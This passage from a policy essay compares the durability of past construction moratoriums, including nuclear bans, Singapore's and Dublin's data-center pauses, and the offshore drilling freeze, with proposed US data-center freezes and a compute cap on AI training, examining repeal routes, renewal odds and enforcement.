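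Thirteen other states adopted some kind of restriction, and almost half of the fourteen have removed theirs in the past decade, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* lists Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana, West Virginia, Illinois and New Jersey. In 2009 the industry had pushed for repeal in six states and failed in all of them, according to the Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*. Rising electricity demand and concern about the climate later changed the politics. When New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, signed her state's repeal in 2026, she said costs would fall only with more energy supply, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*.

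The long life of the nuclear freezes is weaker evidence than it looks that a data center freeze would last. American utilities ordered almost no reactors for decades after 1978, so few companies had much reason to fight the bans. Companies badly want to build data centers now, so a freeze on them would face its hardest opposition in its first year. The offshore drilling freeze faced its hardest opposition only when oil became expensive.

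### Singapore and Dublin

Singapore and Ireland both froze data centers because of limited electricity, and both replaced their freezes with conditions for building.

Singapore's government stopped releasing state land for data centers in 2019, when the centers used about 7 percent of the country's electricity. It ended the pause in January 2022 and invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants. Each facility could draw at most 1.3 times as much power as its computers used, which limited the energy spent on cooling and other overhead.

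By 2023, data centers used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity. The grid operator, EirGrid, had by then practically stopped offering new connections around Dublin and expected this to last until 2028. In December 2025, the energy regulator allowed new connections under strict conditions. A new data center must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can cover its full demand. After a grace period, it must also match at least 80 percent of its yearly use with new renewable power generated in Ireland.

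Neither case tests a change of government, since the same party governed Singapore throughout and Ireland's two main governing parties stayed in office. But they show how a freeze can end under officials who still believe in its purpose. Once the authorities had rules that dealt with the electricity problem, they had little reason to keep refusing every project. The new rules, like the conditions Pallone and Warnock have proposed, don't limit what the computers do.

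### From a council vote to a treaty

The legal form of a measure determines who can end it and how quickly. The table gives typical times because procedures vary by state and town.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | How fast | Would it work for a compute cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council resolution or ordinance | A majority of the council | One meeting, or a few | Hardly, because a company can train elsewhere |
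| Voter-approved charter amendment | The town's voters, and sometimes the state | Usually the next election | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Governor's order | The governor | The same day | Only if existing state law allows it |
| State statute | Both chambers and the governor | Weeks, if one party controls all three | Partly, because companies can move training runs |
| Act of Congress | Both chambers and the president, usually with 60 senators | Months at best, often never | Yes, within the United States |
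| Treaty | In practice, the president | Often six months to a year | Yes, in every country that joins |

A treaty can be easier to undo than a statute, even though it is harder to pass because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. In December 2001, Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles, and the treaty ended the following June. A president could leave an international compute cap in the same way. If Congress also passed the cap as a statute, the cap would remain in American law after a withdrawal.

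New York Governor Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits while officials write rules, according to WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, which carries her announcement. The order is due to lapse in July 2027 unless extended. It resembles the first stage of the fracking ban, but Hochul's stated aims are different. She promises a framework to help towns get millions of dollars from new data centers, so her administration evidently expects construction to resume.

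New York took almost ten years to get from its fracking order to a statute. Even if the state did move toward a permanent ban on data centers, on that schedule it would not have a statute until 2036. Hochul has also said she will ask the legislature to end sales tax exemptions for very large data centers. That change could outlast her freeze because restoring the exemptions would take another law.

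Towns would still have some protection if the order lapsed. In 2014, New York's highest court ruled that the state's oil and gas law did not stop towns from using zoning to ban fracking. The ruling is a useful precedent for a town that wants to exclude data centers, though it doesn't settle every question about them.

The charter bans that Ohio voters approved in November are harder to undo than most local freezes. Under the state constitution, only a city's voters can change its charter, so a new council would have to put a repeal on the ballot, and the lopsided results in places like Trenton would discourage it from trying. The state legislature is the greater danger to the bans, since a general state law can override some local regulations.

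The statewide amendment that Conserve Ohio wants on the 2027 ballot would put the 25-megawatt limit in the state constitution, so legislators could change it only with voters' approval. This would be the hardest of the American freezes under discussion for a new state government to reverse. But the group still has to collect enough signatures.

Supporters of a national freeze could try to get past President Trump's veto in 2027 or 2028 by attaching the freeze to a spending bill, as Congress did to restrict offshore drilling. Unions say the permitting bill Congress passed in December would let developers build data centers on public land. A clause in the next budget could forbid the Interior Department from spending money to approve those data centers. Trump could block the clause only by vetoing the whole spending bill, which might shut down part of the government. But the clause would affect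 only projects that need federal approval, and Congress would have to renew it each year.

Suppose instead that Democrats win full control in 2028 and pass the Sanders bill in 2029. A Republican could not become president by election before January 2033, and until then a Democratic president could veto a repeal. After that, Republicans would still need control of both chambers and usually 60 senators to repeal the law. But Ragusa's ten-year period of greatest repeal risk would run until 2039, so the law would have to survive at least one more presidential election before it became reasonably safe.

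A hostile administration would have other options in the meantime. The bill leaves inspections to the secretary of energy and sets no fines, so a new secretary could inspect less. Congress could cut the enforcement budget. A court might order the department to do its job, but lawsuits take years, and a finished data center is hard to undo.

A compute cap would face the same veto, and fewer levels of government could impose one that worked. Construction freezes can exist in hundreds of towns at once. Trump revoked Biden's reporting threshold on his first day back in office, but a president can't revoke a city charter like that of Piqua, Ohio. A state with many AI companies could try a cap, but it would risk preemption and losing the largest training runs. A cap therefore depends heavily on who controls Washington, where a single election can change the president and the majority in both chambers.

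### Renewing a freeze, revising a cap

A temporary freeze ends unless its supporters win again. Congress renewed the offshore freeze 26 times after first adopting it. If each renewal had a 97 percent chance of passing, and the chances were independent, the probability of winning all 26 would have been

0.97^26 ≈ 0.45.

Even a very popular freeze would thus be more likely than not to lapse before that age. Kysar (2011) argues in a law review article on temporary legislation that expiry dates also make planning harder for governments and companies and give interest groups more chances to extract favors. An open-ended freeze like the one in the Sanders bill avoids these problems.

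Supporters of a cap face a different problem, because a president who disliked it might not need to repeal it. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, leaving a 10^26 FLOP cap unchanged for one four-year term would allow models that had once required

10^26 × 3^4 = 8.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

The law would still be in place, but it would permit models equivalent to those from a training run 81 times the original limit. No legislator would have voted for the change, and few newspapers would report that an agency had left the limit unchanged.

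Congress could protect the cap by writing a schedule of cuts into the law, such as lowering the limit by two-thirds every January. It did something similar in 1990, when it set dates for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The cap would then stay tight if Congress did nothing, and opponents would have to win a vote to stop the cuts.

But the schedule might be wrong. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability fell only 1.7-fold a year. After four years, the scheduled cap would be 10^26 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, when a cap of 10^26 ÷ 1.7^4, or about 1.2 × 10^25, would have been enough to hold ability steady. The law would be about ten times stricter than intended, and companies could fairly complain to Congress. If efficiency improved faster than threefold a year, the cap would become too loose. An agency could correct either error, as long as a hostile president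 didn't control it.

A cap also needs auditors to enforce it, and their agency would need money in every budget. Patashnik and Zelizer describe how the federal housing department failed to reduce residential segregation around 1970, despite support from courts and advocacy groups, because it had too little independence to withstand a backlash. An independent agency funded by licence fees would be better protected. Econofact points out that programs can also create government skills and institutions that make later reforms easier. For example, inspectors who had learned to measure training runs would be useful even if a later Congress changed the limit.

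### Who would notice a repeal?

If a government ended a construction freeze, people near suitable sites would find out when developers applied for permits. Some might also be able to sue. After Zinke ended the coal freeze, seven environmental and citizens' groups, the Northern Cheyenne Tribe and four states sued the government. They eventually lost, but their case brought the freeze back for 18 months.

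American courts usually hear a case only from someone with a concrete injury of their own. A data center's neighbor can point to noise or a falling water table. It is harder to say who could sue if an agency raised a compute cap from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, since the danger would be the same for almost everyone. Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons and give state attorneys general a right to challenge them, but courts might not hear every such case.

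People who want to end a freeze are easy to organize too. Building trades, manufacturers and some longtime environmentalists supported repealing Wisconsin's ban on new nuclear plants, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Wisconsin lifts 33-year ban on new nuclear power plants*. Construction unions already oppose data center freezes, and a recession would strengthen their argument.

A freeze might also gain unexpected support from owners of existing data centers, who can charge more when new ones are illegal. Singapore's data center rents became some of the highest in the world as space ran short. A landlord with no plans to expand could quietly prefer the freeze to continue, much as owners of taxi permits have opposed issuing more. The largest AI companies would probably not support it, because they need more space than they have.

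A cap with licences could similarly create defenders. A company that had paid for audits and strong security to get a licence would not want rivals to avoid those costs, and auditing firms would lose business if the law disappeared. Patashnik and Zelizer note that laws with widely spread benefits can last when they enrich a group of service providers. But these defenders might not care how strict the licensing system was, and could accept an ever-higher cap as long as everyone still had to buy an audit.

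The public could also turn against a cap it did not understand. In 1988, Congress expanded Medicare's coverage and charged wealthier retirees up to $800 more to help pay for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every retiree would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer retirees, who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. A company could tell its customers that a cap would take away the AI tools they use at work, and few of them would be able to check whether that was true.

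### Can a short freeze have lasting effects?

Supporters of a temporary freeze can reply that it doesn't need to be permanent, because companies make long-term investments elsewhere while it is in force. When New York stopped fracking in 2010, drillers could work in the same shale formation across the border in Pennsylvania. By the time the ban became permanent, they had spent years building wells and pipelines there and had less reason to fight for access to New York.

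The effects of the offshore freeze lasted even longer. No company has drilled in federal waters off the Atlantic coast since the freeze lapsed in 2008. The government planned a lease sale off Virginia but canceled it after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and later presidents closed some of the same waters again. The freeze was only one cause, but it had kept companies from building the ports and pipelines that would have given coastal states a stake in drilling.

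Uncertainty can itself discourage investment. The government planned offshore leasing at least five years ahead, but Congress set the rules one year at a time. Hagerty reports that this disrupted development and that opponents of drilling considered the disruption a benefit. A county that has frozen data center construction could do so again, so a lender may charge more for a project there or refuse to finance it.

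These examples are much stronger evidence that a freeze can move construction elsewhere than that it can reduce the total. While Singapore was refusing new data centers, the neighboring Malaysian state of Johor became one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets. The freeze saved electricity in Singapore, but companies still built in the region. To limit the total, a freeze has to cover most of the places where companies could build, which is why the Sanders bill includes export controls.

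A national freeze that did reduce the total would keep some of its effect after repeal, because large data centers take years to plan, connect and build. If a new Congress ended a three-year freeze in 2033, projects that companies had not started would not open that year, and probably not the next. Companies that had used the freeze to prepare would catch up sooner.

The effects of a compute cap could disappear much faster. Under a cap, companies would keep building data centers and buying chips to serve their customers. If Congress repealed a 10^26 FLOP cap, a company with 100,000 suitable chips could switch them to training the next day and exceed the old limit in about a month. A company with a million chips could exceed it in three days, or spend the month on a run ten times as large.
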